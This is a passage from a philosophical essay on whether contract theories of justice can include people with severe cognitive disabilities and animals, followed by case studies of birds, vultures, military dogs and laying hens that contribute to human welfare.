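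Gauthier accepted that his theory leaves out a person who can never return a benefit. Most other contract theorists want to include her, but they have to add something to the contract to do it. The addition may be too narrow to cover her, or so wide that it also covers dogs and hares.

### Rawls's postponement

Rawls starts with citizens he calls "fully cooperating members of society over a complete life" and asks what terms would be fair among them. He knows that illness, accident or lifelong disability prevents some people from fitting this description. He calls their care a pressing practical question but leaves it to legislators, who will know how common each condition is and what it costs to treat. Nussbaum reports that he conceded his theory might fail on this problem and on the question of what people owe to animals.

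Kittay objects that Rawls leaves dependency out from the start. Nussbaum summarises her case in five points. Rawls assumes that justice applies among people of roughly equal power, which leaves out the relationship between a parent and a baby. He imagines citizens who cooperate fully all their lives, and who do so as equals. His list of the goods that a society should distribute includes income and wealth but not care. Finally, he thinks of free people as those who can make claims on their own behalf, which Sesha cannot do. Nussbaum adds that dependency is common. In the late 1990s, nearly one in four American households was caring at home for a relative or friend over fifty.

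In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls holds that people owe justice to anyone with the capacity to form a conception of her own good and the capacity for a sense of justice, meaning a desire to act on fair principles. A minimum of each is enough, and having more of either brings no extra rights. The capacities can also be latent, so babies qualify. Rawls says that people who permanently lack them may present a difficulty, which he does not try to resolve. He also leaves open whether the capacities are necessary, so his theory does not exclude Sesha from justice, but nothing in it includes her either.

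He is firmer about animals. He says people owe them compassion and humanity but not justice, because animals cannot reciprocate. If this is a good reason to exclude a dog from justice, it looks like an equally good reason to exclude Sesha.

### The argument from species overlap

Philosophers who defend animals have turned this problem into an argument:

1. Some humans lack the capacities whose absence is supposed to exclude animals from full moral status, such as the capacity to reason about rules or make agreements.
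2. Those humans have full moral status.
3. If some beings have full moral status without these capacities, then lacking them cannot be enough to exclude anyone.
4. So the lack of these capacities cannot be what excludes animals.

Many philosophers call this the argument from marginal cases. Bauer and Svolba report in *Justice at the Margins* that Oscar Horta prefers "species overlap", because "marginal" draws attention to capacities and away from relationships, which some people also use to set humans apart.

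The argument is valid, but it shows only that a hare's inability to reason or reciprocate cannot be the reason for giving it a lower status than Sesha. It does not show that the two have the same status. Someone who wants to exclude animals from moral status has to find another difference that matters morally, and the usual candidates are potential, species membership and relationships.

An appeal to potential, as in Rawls's theory, covers most babies but not Sesha, who will never have a sense of justice. Including her because she would have had one if her brain had developed differently would also mean including a hare, which would have had one if its brain had developed differently enough. The philosopher Michael Tooley imagined an injection that would make a kitten grow up with a human mind, and argued that kittens would not gain a right to life merely because the drug existed.

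Potential also seems to be the wrong reason for protecting babies. A baby with a fatal illness and a month to live will never grow up to take part in society, but hardly anyone thinks her doctors may therefore withhold painkillers.

### Beings of a human kind

Scanlon relies on species, or something close to it. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he holds that people owe justification at least to every being of a kind that is normally able to judge reasons. Humans are such a kind, so Sesha is included even though she cannot judge reasons herself. Scanlon adds that people like her are born to parents to whom others already owe justification, and that this gives everyone reason to treat them as human. A trustee can object to a principle on Sesha's behalf by asking what she could reasonably reject, given what is good and bad for her.

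A trustee could also speak for a hare, and Scanlon discusses this as an option for anyone who thinks people can wrong an animal. In *Contractualism and Animals* (1992), Peter Carruthers, a contractualist who thinks they cannot, objects to a similar proposal. It would give animals representatives behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, which hides from the parties who they will turn out to be. Carruthers argues that nobody would appoint such representatives without already believing that animals have moral standing, so the contract would no longer explain that belief. He adds that plants, mountains and ancient buildings might then have representatives too.

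The point about mountains is weak. Nothing is good or bad for a mountain, so its trustee would have no interests to represent, unlike the trustee of a hare caught in a snare. The charge of circularity is stronger, but it applies equally to Sesha's trustee, because somebody has to decide that she should have one for a reason other than her ability to take part in the contract.

The argument then depends on whether belonging to a kind is a good reason for having moral status. Carl Cohen, an American philosopher, argues that individual humans don't have to prove they are capable of moral judgement, and that people keep their moral nature even when a disability prevents them from exercising it. A New York appeals court reasoned similarly in 2014, when it refused campaigners' request to recognise a chimpanzee's right to freedom because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. The court noted that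 some humans cannot bear them either, but said that humans collectively can.

Bauer and Svolba reply that this gives no reason to assign status by kind rather than by individual. They consider the appeal to misfortune one of the most promising defences of status by kind. Sesha missed something open to her as a human being, while a mouse could not have become rational without ceasing to be a mouse. So people pity her for lacking reason, but not the mouse. But the misfortune does not make an experiment hurt her more than the mouse, and it is not obvious why bad luck should give anyone a right.

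One might answer that misfortune leaves people open to exploitation, and that it is wrong to use someone in a way that would have been wrong if she had not been unlucky. Bauer and Svolba imagine a researcher who agrees that such a disability is a tragedy and proposes to get some good out of it by testing drugs on the people who have it. Most people would find this abominable, but only because they already think those people have a right not to be used. Recognizing the misfortune does not commit the researcher to leaving them alone.

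### Families and social stability

Kittay thinks a person's moral standing depends on her relations with other people as well as her mental capacities, and that philosophers are wrong to examine only the latter. Everyone, in her view, is some mother's child, and someone who harms Sesha harms a person whom others have raised and cared for. This view is closer than any test of reasoning to how most people think about their own families.

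But some children have little or no family. *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive Disability Ethics and Policies* compares Kittay's theory with that of Jeff McMahan, who bases full moral status on psychological capacities. It concludes that neither theory adequately supports its defender's claims about infants with severe cognitive disabilities or infants whose families do not support them. Kittay can answer that an abandoned child still had a mother, but every young hare has a mother too. If she means a shared life instead, that would include a dog that has lived with someone for ten years but exclude the abandoned child. Relationships explain why parents owe more to their own child than to someone else's better than they explain moral status.

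Carruthers uses family ties differently, to show what rules self-interested people would choose. In *The Animals Issue*, a later essay, he assumes that most animals have beliefs and desires, and that many consciously feel pain and fear. But he argues that they lack moral standing because they are not rational agents, by which he means creatures that can govern themselves by general rules and think about the good and bad effects of everyone following those rules.

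Babies and Sesha are not rational agents either. But Carruthers argues that the people making the contract want rules that will keep the peace, and they know that most people care about their children and ageing parents as much as about anything. If the law protected these relatives only as it protects property, the state could harvest a senile man's organs or use a baby in a painful experiment, as long as it compensated the family. Families would resist with violence. Because the contractors can foresee this, they should give moral standing to every human being.

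Some societies have abandoned the weaker of two twins or left old people to die in the snow. Carruthers replies that these practices were sustained by traditional beliefs, which modern people are free to question. He also points out that the societies were close to starvation and withdrew help instead of killing. Countries more like our own are a more awkward case, because they shut people like Sesha away and did not collapse as a result. Nussbaum says that in another era Sesha would probably have died in infancy or lived in an institution with minimal care.

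The argument also does little for someone with no relatives to fight for her. Carruthers tries to cover her with a second, slippery-slope argument. No sharp line separates people who can just about reason morally from those who cannot, so officials allowed to exclude the second group will soon exclude some of the first, by mistake or on purpose. The line between humans and other animals is much clearer, so a rule that protects all humans is safer for everybody. This argument protects the person without a family only because excluding her would put others at risk. If a reliable test of moral reasoning became available, contractors would no longer have this reason to protect her.

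Carruthers denies that this makes Sesha a second-class moral citizen. He says she would have the same basic protections as everyone else, even though the reasons for giving them to her are indirect. But in *Disability and Contractual Expectations*, his précis of the book *The Disabled Contract*, Jonas-Sébastien Beaudry argues that recent attempts to bring people with severe intellectual disabilities into the contract either fail or make their moral status derivative or contingent. On Carruthers's account, Sesha's status seems to be both, since it derives from other people's attachments and fears and would change if they did. This account might well produce good laws for Sesha, but it doesn't explain why someone who hurts her wrongs her.

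Carruthers thinks the attachment argument does not cover pets. He doubts that attachment to pets is universal, and says it rarely goes as deep as attachment to relatives. If it got in the way of good moral decisions, people could arrange society so that fewer of them became so attached. He sets aside the violence that campaigners have used on behalf of animals, because they act on moral beliefs, and the contractors may not assume any moral beliefs before they agree on the rules.

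That leaves only indirect duties concerning animals. They arise partly from respect for animal lovers, much as a duty not to deface a fine old building arises from respect for people who enjoy it. Carruthers admits that this cannot explain why torturing a cat at home is wrong if nobody will find out. He therefore also appeals to what the act reveals about the torturer's character, but this is open to the same objection as Kant's view of cruelty.

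### Trust instead of bargaining

In *Justice through Trust*, Silvers and Francis (2005) think that Sesha can take part in a social contract herself. They argue that this seems impossible only because philosophers picture the contract as a bargaining session, where a person needs a strategy and something to offer. They propose treating it as a way of building trust. Following Annette Baier, they define trusting someone as accepting her power over something one cares about, while confident that she will not use it to do harm.

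Almost everyone can trust other people. Silvers and Francis say that Sesha clearly does, and that she withdraws her trust when people do not deserve it. Her carers have to learn what she will accept, so she helps to shape the rules they live by even though she could never state one. On this account, the principles develop over time from the practices that let people rely on one another, rather than all being chosen at a single meeting.

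Silvers and Francis argue that a strong person gains from keeping faith with Sesha, even though Sesha can neither reward nor punish him. They use Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. The farmer whose corn ripens later will refuse to help with the first harvest unless he trusts his neighbour to help him in return. People decide whom to trust partly by watching how others behave when they could get away with behaving badly, so someone who keeps faith with Sesha gives everyone else good evidence that they can rely on him. Silvers and Francis call this indirect reciprocity, because the return comes from a society in which people help each other rather than from the person who received the help.

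They also describe what happens when people break this kind of trust. In the United States, sheltered workshops paid blind people much less than other workers to make brooms, with no minimum wage or unemployment insurance. Jacobus tenBroek, who founded the National Federation of the Blind, said this undermined trust in the country's commitment to democracy.

Trust gives Sesha a more active part than any trustee could, and it fits her life better than bargaining does. It explains less convincingly why the strong must treat her well. People can rely on one another while mistreating outsiders, and many slave owners no doubt kept their word to other slave owners. Silvers and Francis also accept that people in a deep coma or a persistent vegetative state presumably cannot trust. If people enter the contract through trust, there must be some other basis for including those who cannot.

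Silvers and Francis's account of trust also covers some animals. They mention George Pitcher's story of a feral dog that gradually came to trust people and that people learned to trust. They hold that humans owe trustworthiness to animals that can trust them, and that the case against eating animals is clearest for pets. On their view, an individual dog therefore has a claim, but people have no duty of justice to preserve dogs as a species.

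If duties depend on trust, a hare that runs from everyone is owed nothing, at least not directly. Oddly, a person could then avoid having duties to an animal by making sure that it never trusted him. The same would apply to a child whom everyone had neglected from birth. Silvers and Francis reject this for humans. They say that some people find trust much harder than others do, and that those around them must then make a greater effort to deserve it. That sounds right, but it suggests that people owe the child something before she trusts anyone.

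### Hiding one's species

A simpler way to include Sesha is to change what the parties know behind the veil of ignorance. Rawls hides their class and talents from them because, as the philosopher Mark Rowlands points out, nobody deserves the class or talents she was born with, so they should not determine what she gets. But nobody deserves to be human or able to reason either, so Rowlands concludes that the veil should hide these facts too. The parties can still reason while they choose the rules, but they do not know whether they will be able to afterwards, or whether they will be Sesha, her carer or a hare. So they have a selfish motive to protect every being that can suffer.

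Tom Regan had made a similar proposal, and Carruthers gives two replies to it. In his later essay he says that the veil is meant to hide facts that people widely agree are morally irrelevant, such as race, and that people do not agree about species. But whether species matters is the question in dispute, so this reply does little to settle it. The reply in his earlier chapter is more serious. Carruthers thinks humans construct morality in order to live together, and he argues that if the contract covered animals equally, it would no longer explain where morality comes from or why anyone should care about it. This objection matters a great deal to someone who asks what she gains by being moral, but less to someone who already wants to justify her conduct to others and is asking who they include.

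Rowlands's version has its own problem with how the parties would weigh one life against another. Small wild animals are so numerous that a party who expected to be a typical sentient being might give up nearly everything humans value to make life slightly better for mice. Rawls's parties do not calculate odds this way and look mainly at the worst position they could end up in, but it is hard to compare the worst human position with a hen's.

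Bauer and Svolba try to distinguish Sesha's case from the hen's. They argue that people behind the veil will protect everyone they can recognise themselves in. Recognition can mean imagining what it would be like to live someone's life, or just thinking that with different luck one might have been in her place. A person can think this about Sesha, they say, but cannot successfully imagine being a cat.

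This matches what most people believe, and it explains why someone who will never need a carer might still vote for a law that provides one. But it makes a being's status depend on what other people can imagine. Sesha's inner life is hard to imagine, and if her disability was there from conception, it isn't clear that anyone else could have been born with it. A hare's life as a whole may be impossible to imagine, but most people can imagine what it feels when a wire tightens round its leg.

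The table shows whom each addition would cover if it worked.

| What brings a being into the contract | A baby | Sesha | A pet dog | A wild hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sense of justice, present or latent | Yes | No | No | No |
| Belonging to a kind that normally judges reasons | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Social stability and the slippery slope | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Contractors who can recognise themselves in it | Yes | Yes | No | No |
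| The capacity to trust people, and a position to do so | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A trustee for any being with a point of view | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A veil that hides species and rationality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Who makes the rules and whom they are for

Silvers and Francis report Nussbaum's argument that contract theorists wrongly treat the people who choose just principles and the people who benefit from them as the same group. Carruthers does so openly when he describes moral rules as made "by rational agents for rational agents". Only rational agents can make rules, so it is hard to dispute that moral rules are made by them. But it does not follow that the rules are made for rational agents, as Baier's point against Hume about children and the law shows.

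Nussbaum argues that Rawls cannot separate the two groups by supposing that his parties don't know whether they will have a disability, unless he gives up much of his theory. He identifies the worst-off people by their income and wealth, but someone who needs a wheelchair and an adapted van to get to work can be worse off than another person with the same income. If he also counted physical needs, it would be much harder to say who is worst off.

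Her other reason concerns productivity. She says workplaces and streets already cater to the limitations of typical people, since nobody builds staircases with steps for giants. Ramps and audio signs would let many disabled people do the same jobs as everyone else. But Nussbaum accepts that redesigning everything for a small number of people often costs more than their extra work brings in, and that some people could not work in any case. Parties seeking mutual advantage would then have a reason to leave these people out. Legislators could still help them afterwards, but Nussbaum thinks this would be charity and not basic justice.

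Nussbaum proposes to start instead from what people need in order to live with dignity. On her capabilities approach, a just society brings everyone, as far as it can, up to a threshold in a list of important abilities, regardless of what they produce. Silvers and Francis worry that the threshold could encourage people to see those who cannot reach it as tragic, and to press them into painful treatments that would make them more like everyone else. (Nussbaum used the word "tragedy" in the version they discuss, and later dropped it.) The worry is fair, though a person can insist that Sesha have a wheelchair and good company without wishing she were someone else.

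A defender of Rawls can also dispute the charge about mutual advantage. Silvers and Francis quote Andrews Reath, who replied to Nussbaum that justice as fairness is not a bargaining theory and that mutual advantage does not motivate the agreement. If he is right, the parties are seeking terms that anyone could accept, and Sesha's productivity is irrelevant. Textual evidence supports Nussbaum, since Rawls adopts Hume's assumption of rough equality and keeps referring to cooperation, but a contractualist need not defend everything Rawls wrote.

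On the best contractualist answer, therefore, reasoners make the rules but must justify them to, or on behalf of, every being for whom things can go well or badly. Bauer and Svolba's central point is that the beneficiaries need not be persons, though the parties must be. Sesha has a trustee because her life can go better or worse for her, not because her parents would riot or because she resembles someone who can reason. The trustee does not bargain, so it does not matter that Sesha has nothing to offer. Nussbaum feared that a trustee who was also a party to the contract would look after her own interests first, but the trustee has no such temptation if she does not know which interests will turn out to be hers.

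This is still a contract theory, not a form of utilitarianism. Suppose that a painful experiment on Sesha would cure a mild headache for each of a million people. A utilitarian has to add up the headaches, and enough of them would justify the experiment. A contractualist compares Sesha's objection with each headache sufferer's separately, and rejects the experiment because hers is stronger than any one of theirs.

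The answer has a price, which is that the hare gets a trustee as well. A contractualist could refuse to pay it by admitting only beings of a human kind, but then she needs a reason why kinds matter, and the attempts to supply one have not gone well. It seems better to accept the hare. She may still give its objections less weight than a human's if it has less at stake, for instance because it has no plans for next year. She can't give them less weight because the hare is useless. But she has now decided who counts by asking who can fare well or badly, and that is very close to what sentientists have said all along. (It would also give humans a claim on AI systems that did not need them, if those systems cared about justifying themselves to anyone.)

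Beaudry is more pessimistic about the tradition as a whole. In *Beyond Contractual Relations*, the last chapter of his book, he accepts that a social contract can justify a robust status for many people with cognitive impairments, but denies that it can do so for everyone with a severe intellectual disability. He is surely right about contracts that require people to contribute. Whether he is right about the version with trustees depends partly on whether it still counts as a contract, a question of labels that makes little difference to Sesha.

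### The objection to the comparison

Many disability scholars object to using people like Sesha as a test case for animals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, philosophers who question the moral status of people with the most significant cognitive disabilities often compare them with animals that supposedly have similar or greater abilities. Critics such as Licia Carlson and Kittay find these comparisons unnecessary and offensive. The philosopher Alice Crary has traced the history of such comparisons in Europe and the English-speaking world, where people used them to urge others to subordinate, abuse and kill disabled people.

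Part of the objection is that philosophers often do not know the people they are writing about. Jamie Bérubé's father, the literary critic Michael Bérubé, described in Crooked Timber's *More untimely stuff about disability* (2008) how he met McMahan and Peter Singer at a conference and found that they really did treat cognitive capacity as a measure of moral status. He had told the audience there that he and Jamie had been discussing the film *Babe* for five years. It had introduced Jamie to the question of whether it is right to eat animals, and to the various theories about why people eat some and not others. (Jamie is not a case of species overlap, of course, but writers on the subject have not always been careful about who is.)

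A defender of animals can reply that her argument takes Sesha's full status as a premise and is meant to raise the status of animals, not to lower anyone's. But a reader who accepts the rest of the argument and wants to keep treating animals as he does can avoid its conclusion by rejecting premise 2, which would deny Sesha full status. Philosophers disagree about whether he may reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Kittay, who holds that no argument should persuade people that dangerous experiments on someone like her daughter are acceptable, with McMahan, who thinks that even convictions this firm are open to scrutiny. Singer gives such convictions no special authority.

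Kittay has the stronger position, at least on what to do when the premises conflict. People are far more certain that it would be wrong to experiment on Sesha than they are of any theory about rational agency, so they should give up the theory first. This doesn't refute the argument from species overlap, which relies on the same certainty. But comparing people like Sesha to animals can harm people who cannot answer back, and defenders of animals rarely need the comparison. They can argue that a hare's pain is a reason not to set snares without mentioning Sesha.

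## Birds, hens and working dogs: animals that do contribute

In March 1902, eleven European governments signed the *Convention for the Protection of Birds Useful to Agriculture* in Paris. Bowman (2014), in *The 1902 Convention for the Protection of Birds*, calls it the first significant treaty on bird conservation. The treaty sorted birds by what the birds did for people, so it illustrates what happens when an animal's protection depends on its contribution.

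Most of the birds on the useful list eat insects, including swallows, swifts, woodpeckers, titmice, warblers, robins and nightingales. The list also includes two storks and eight kinds of owl, presumably because owls catch mice and voles. The signatories agreed to work towards a complete ban on killing these birds or destroying their nests and eggs.

A separate list of "noxious" birds includes most birds of prey that hunt by day. The bearded vulture, osprey, goshawk, sparrowhawk, harriers, and all eagles and kites are on it, as are all falcons except the common kestrel, lesser kestrel and red-footed falcon, which eat a lot of voles and insects. The list also includes ravens, magpies, jays, herons, pelicans, cormorants and one owl, the eagle owl.

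A state could exempt any bird from protection if its legislature considered the bird harmful to human interests, namely shooting, fishing or local farming. If a state had no official list of birds that harmed farming, the noxious list applied by default, so the osprey was classed as harmful to farming even though it lives on fish. People were allowed to kill these birds but not required to.

An earlier wording of the treaty set a close season from 1 March to 15 September for all birds except game and harmful species. The final wording covered only the useful list, so a bird that was neither useful nor harmful lost its close season. Officials could license a fruit grower to shoot even useful birds that were doing real damage, whatever good those birds did elsewhere. The duty to spare a swallow was indirect, owed to the farmers who benefited when it ate insects, and nothing in the text suggests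 that anyone owed the swallow a return for its work.

### From useful birds to all birds

Many of the same states replaced the treaty with the *International Convention for the Protection of Birds* (1950), which came into force in 1963. They declared that all birds should "as a matter of principle" be protected, in the interests of science, nature and each nation's economy. Every species was to be protected at least during the breeding season, and species in danger of extinction or of scientific interest were to be protected all year. A state could still issue permits to kill a species that was threatening crops, game or fish in a particular region, and could list birds that people could lawfully hunt.

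The European Union's *Directive 2009/147/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), usually called the Birds Directive, updates a 1979 law. It covers every bird species that occurs naturally in the wild in the EU's European territory, and makes deliberate killing illegal unless an exception applies. Some species may be hunted, but not while they are rearing young. To allow any other killing, a state must have a listed reason, such as preventing serious damage to crops, and must show that there is no other satisfactory solution. Another listed reason is protecting other wildlife, which is also New Zealand's reason for killing introduced predators. States must now take special measures to conserve the habitats of species including the bearded vulture, osprey, peregrine and eagle owl, all of which were classed as "noxious" in 1902.

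The burden of proof has therefore moved since 1902, when someone had to show that a bird was useful before it got full protection. Now someone has to show that it is doing serious harm before people may shoot it. This is a big improvement for ospreys, but it doesn't recognise their moral status. The directive's preamble describes wild birds as a common heritage of Europeans and their conservation as the management of natural resources. Its target is the size of populations, and a population can thrive even when many of its birds are in poor health. Lawmakers had widened their idea of what birds do for people, from eating caterpillars to maintaining a natural balance that nobody fully understands.

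### India's vultures

They had good reason to widen it, as India's vultures show. India may once have had more than 50 million vultures. Their numbers fell by over 95% within a few years in the late 1990s, and only a few thousand remain. The cause was diclofenac, a common painkiller that became cheap after a patent expired. Farmers gave it to their cattle from 1994, and vultures that ate the carcass of a treated cow died of kidney failure within weeks. Scientists discovered this only in 2004. The Indian government banned veterinary use of the drug in 2006, but some farmers kept using it.

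A group of vultures can strip a dead cow to the bone in 40 minutes. Dogs and rats leave much of the flesh to rot, and they spread rabies and other diseases. In *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*, Frank and Sudarshan (2024) estimate how the loss of the vultures affected human health.

Frank and Sudarshan used maps of the vultures' range because they had no earlier count of the birds. They explain in an appendix that no one had carried out large, repeated surveys because people had always thought vultures too numerous to count. They divided districts into those where the habitat suited vultures and those where it mostly didn't, then compared how death rates in the two groups changed after 1994, a method called difference-in-differences. If deaths rose by 1 per 1,000 people in the vulture districts and by 0.6 elsewhere, they would attribute the extra 0.4 to the loss of the vultures.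 This works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, as they had between 1988 and 1993.

The main sample was 153 districts with complete records from 1988 to 2005. By 2000–2005 the death rate in the vulture districts was higher by 0.48 per 1,000 people than it would otherwise have been, which is 4.7% of the national rate before the collapse. Frank and Sudarshan put the toll at about 104,000 additional deaths a year, and the economic loss at $69.4 billion a year. (A simpler version of the comparison, which did not allow for separate trends in each state, gave an increase of 1.26 per 1,000, so they were being fairly cautious.)

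Other evidence fits the explanation. Death rates rose more in vulture districts with a lot of livestock, and so a lot of carcasses. National sales of rabies vaccine climbed sharply after 1996, and faecal bacteria in urban water more than doubled in vulture districts relative to others.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. India's civil registers missed about half of all deaths. The method allows for constant under-reporting, but its results could be biased if reporting improved faster in some districts than in others. When Frank and Sudarshan extended the analysis to 324 districts with patchier records, their preferred method gave a smaller estimate that was compatible with no effect, although the result for urban areas held up. Other researchers have disputed the finding because of the data quality. But even if the true toll were a quarter of the estimate, the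 vultures' contribution would still be enormous.

Indian farmers always knew that vultures disposed of dead cattle, but nobody knew how many people were alive because of it. The Wildlife Institute of India (2025) describes its 2023–2025 assessment as the first systematic one across the country, so the full count came about thirty years after the collapse began. Someone who says that an animal contributes nothing may therefore only be reporting what people have measured. The people who drew up the 1902 list might have thought that the bearded vulture contributed nothing, though it lives mostly on the bones of dead animals. A hare may also do something for people that no one has thought to look for.

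This is a good reason to be careful with poisons, but a weak basis for a moral claim. Some animals will prove useless or harmful however carefully anyone measures. A vulture's value also depends on what else is available to dispose of carcasses. Frank and Sudarshan estimate that a national network of machines to dispose of dead cows would cost about $768 million a year. If India built one, the vultures would contribute far less, even though they would be the same animals.

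### Whether people can be in debt to a bird

The vultures helped Indians only by accident, while eating, and people do not normally feel indebted for accidental help. This is a reason to doubt that Indians owed the vultures a good deal, though the principle of fair return seems to imply that they did.

Robert Nozick raised a related difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined someone who throws books into people's houses and then demands payment, and argued that nobody can put others in debt by giving them benefits they never asked for. If he is right, a town that did nothing to attract vultures owes them nothing for their services, just as it owes nothing to the wind that clears its smoke. (The vultures could not withhold the service either, so like D, whose house sheltered his neighbours' field, they would get nothing from a bargain.)

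The comparison with the wind isn't quite fair, because a vulture can benefit from being treated well. Nozick's objection still has some force against a debt to wild birds, but it has much less against a debt to animals that people breed, train or confine for what they provide. A farmer buys the hens, collects the eggs and sells them, so he can't say that the benefit was forced on him. Producing eggs is also a burden on the hen, while a vulture loses nothing by eating a dead cow. The case for fair return is therefore much stronger for hens and working dogs than for vultures.

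### Retired dogs

The United States used thousands of dogs in the Vietnam War and left most of them behind or had them killed. For decades afterwards the armed forces usually put down dogs that were too old to work. Congress changed this in 2000 with Robby's Law, named after a military dog whose former handler had tried to adopt him. The law allowed the armed forces to give retired dogs to former handlers, police forces or other people able to care for them.

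Congress has since strengthened the law. The armed forces must now offer a suitable dog for adoption at the end of its "useful life" and give former handlers priority. They may charge nothing for the adoption. If nobody suitable can take the dog where it is stationed, they must move it to a place in the United States where someone might adopt it.

A retired bomb-detection dog has no leverage, because it no longer does any work that it could withhold. A self-interested army would put the dog down to avoid the trouble of keeping it, which is roughly what the army used to do. People who supported the law tended to say that the dogs had earned a decent retirement by serving, which is a straightforward appeal to fair return.

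There are other explanations, though. Handlers love their dogs, and a soldier who has relied on a dog under fire has his own claim to keep it, so some of what Congress granted may be owed to the handler. The dogs also get fairly little in return. A defence act signed in 2013 let the Defense Department set up veterinary care for retired dogs but barred it from using federal money to do so. The adopter or a charity pays to treat an old dog's bad hips, so the army, which benefited from the dog's work, leaves most of the debt to people who are fond of the dog.

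### Laying hens

Laying hens contribute far more in total than all the world's working dogs. In the early 2020s there were roughly 8 billion of them, laying well over 1.5 trillion eggs a year, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. A modern hen on a commercial farm lays about 300 eggs a year, while her wild ancestor, the red junglefowl, lays perhaps 10 to 15. By the time a farmer disposes of a commercial hen, she has laid roughly ten times her own weight in eggs.

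Farmers usually send hens to slaughter at about 18 months, when they begin to lay fewer eggs, though some farmers now keep them until about two years. A hen can live for about eight years. Laying also weakens her bones, because she draws calcium from them to make the shells. In 2021, researchers at the University of Copenhagen reported that about 85% of Danish laying hens had a broken keel bone, the ridge that anchors the wing muscles. The fractures occurred in barn and free-range flocks as well as in caged ones.

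Legal protection varies a lot. The EU has banned old battery cages since 2012 but still permits larger ones with a perch and a nest. These must give each hen at least 750 square centimetres, about a fifth more than a sheet of A4 paper. In the United States, the agriculture department does not apply the federal law on humane slaughter to poultry.

If people rewarded animals according to their contribution, hens would be treated fairly well. One reason people don't is that a single dog's work is easier to see. A dog that finds a bomb may save several lives in an afternoon and be remembered by name, while a single hen only provides eggs. Fair return is proportionate, so the hen may well be owed less than the dog. But she is owed something, and the difference in how they are treated is far greater than the difference in what they contribute.

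Leverage explains more of it. A frightened or bored dog searches badly, so its handler has a practical reason to keep it willing. A hen keeps laying in conditions she would leave at once if she could. Very bad conditions do reduce her output, but one hen laying fewer eggs won't make the farmer change them, because he cares about the output of the whole shed and may earn more by adding birds even if each then lays a little less.

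He could reply that he has already given her food, warmth and protection from foxes in return. This is partly right, since a well-kept hen is safer than a junglefowl. But he would have to supply most of it anyway to get any eggs, just as he has to put diesel in his tractor. A return for the eggs would have to include something good for the hen beyond what keeps her laying, such as more room, or a breed that lays fewer eggs and suffers fewer broken bones.

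What is owed to a hen might also include retirement. A hen eats about 40 kilograms of feed a year. If feed costs 30 cents a kilogram, feeding her for six more years would cost $72, or about 20 cents for each egg if she laid 350. Some people would happily pay that, but most egg producers could not absorb it and would keep far fewer hens. Perhaps this is why people find it easier to discuss retirement for working dogs.

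### Domestication as a bargain

Some writers think farm animals have already received their side of the exchange, because domestication itself benefited them. In *The Covenant of the Wild* (1992), the science writer Stephen Budiansky argued that some animals began to live near human settlements because they found food and safety there, and that those that tolerated people left more offspring. On his account, domestication benefited both sides and was not simply a matter of people capturing and subduing wild animals. There are now more than three chickens for every person, while many wild birds are in decline.

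This account is plausible as history for some species, most obviously dogs, whose ancestors may have scavenged around camps. But the gain it describes is in numbers. A lineage of chickens can multiply while each chicken in it has a miserable life, and only the individual chickens can feel anything. If numbers were the measure, the move from farmyards to battery cages would count as a great benefit to hens.

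One variant of the argument is that the individual animal does gain. The Victorian critic Leslie Stephen remarked that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig, since without it there would be no pigs. Henry Salt, who campaigned for animals, replied in 1914 that this compares existence with non-existence, and that a pig who never existed would not have missed anything. Philosophers still disagree about whether coming into existence can benefit someone. But even if it can, that doesn't settle how we should treat the pig afterwards. Parents give their children life, but they may not treat them however they like, even if the children would still rather have been born.

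In *The Idea of the Domesticated Animal Contract* (1997), Clare Palmer objected that the supposed bargain between humans and domesticated animals lacks nearly everything that makes a contract binding. The animals could not agree to terms they did not understand, and they were not free or equal parties. Human breeders also changed the animals' bodies and temperaments, so their descendants could not return to the wild even if they wanted to.

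An animal that stays with people does not thereby consent to the arrangement if it has no tolerable alternative. Hume made a similar point about people in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), in reply to philosophers who held that a man who stays in his country agrees to its government. One might as well say, he answered, that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying on board, when his only alternative is to jump into the sea. A caged hen cannot leave at all, and a modern hen that left its shed would probably not survive long. Some dogs and cats can leave, and many choose to stay, which is some evidence that they like the arrangement.

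Because a hen cannot leave, it is also hard to say what she has gained. Gauthier's comparison with how she would have fared without people doesn't help, because a hen from a commercial breed would not exist without them, and would probably die soon if they released her now. Counting her daily feed as a gain over starving in a wood would give people credit for solving a problem they created.

Duties to domestic animals may rest on something other than what the animals contribute. In *Zoopolis*, Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that humans owe these animals membership in society because humans brought them into it and made them dependent on it. Membership would include a say in matters where the animals' preferences can guide people. The argument also applies to a dog that has never worked.

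### Rights at work

Others take the idea of contribution more literally and propose to treat some animals as workers. In *Labour Rights for Animals* (2016), the political theorist Alasdair Cochrane argues that working animals should have rights like those of human employees, including safe conditions, rest, retirement and representation. Charlotte Blattner, a legal scholar, adds a right to choose one's work freely. A trainer can give a dog such a choice by offering it a task, letting it walk away and seeing whether it comes back. *Animal Labour* (2020), a collection Blattner edited with Kendra Coulter and Kymlicka, contains conflicting views on whether recognising animals as workers would free them from exploitation or just make the exploitation look respectable.

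The proposal's important improvement on Robby's Law is that the employer would owe the dog its retirement, so the army could not leave the cost to whoever loved the dog. The proposal would also apply during the dog's career, when a bad handler can do the most damage.

The case for labour rights is less clear for hens. If work means performing a task, a police dog works but a hen doesn't, because her body lays eggs whether or not she takes any interest in laying them. The anthropologist Les Beldo has used the phrase "metabolic labor" for what chickens' bodies do on farms, and this broader idea of work seems to better reflect what hens give up. But a right to refuse would mean little to a hen, because she can't choose to stop laying. The work would end only if people stopped breeding hens like her. Some defenders of animals, such as the legal scholar Gary Francione, think people should stop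 breeding domestic animals altogether, and worry that labour rights would make it easier to continue.

Human workers won labour rights partly by striking. Historians of animal labour, Jason Hribal in particular, point out that horses and oxen have balked, bolted and kicked, and that owners sometimes had to adjust. But owners also responded with stronger harnesses and more docile breeds. A union representative for animals would be a human appealing to other humans, and could not call a strike. The dog might get far better terms, but it would still depend on people to honour them.

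### The hen's brother

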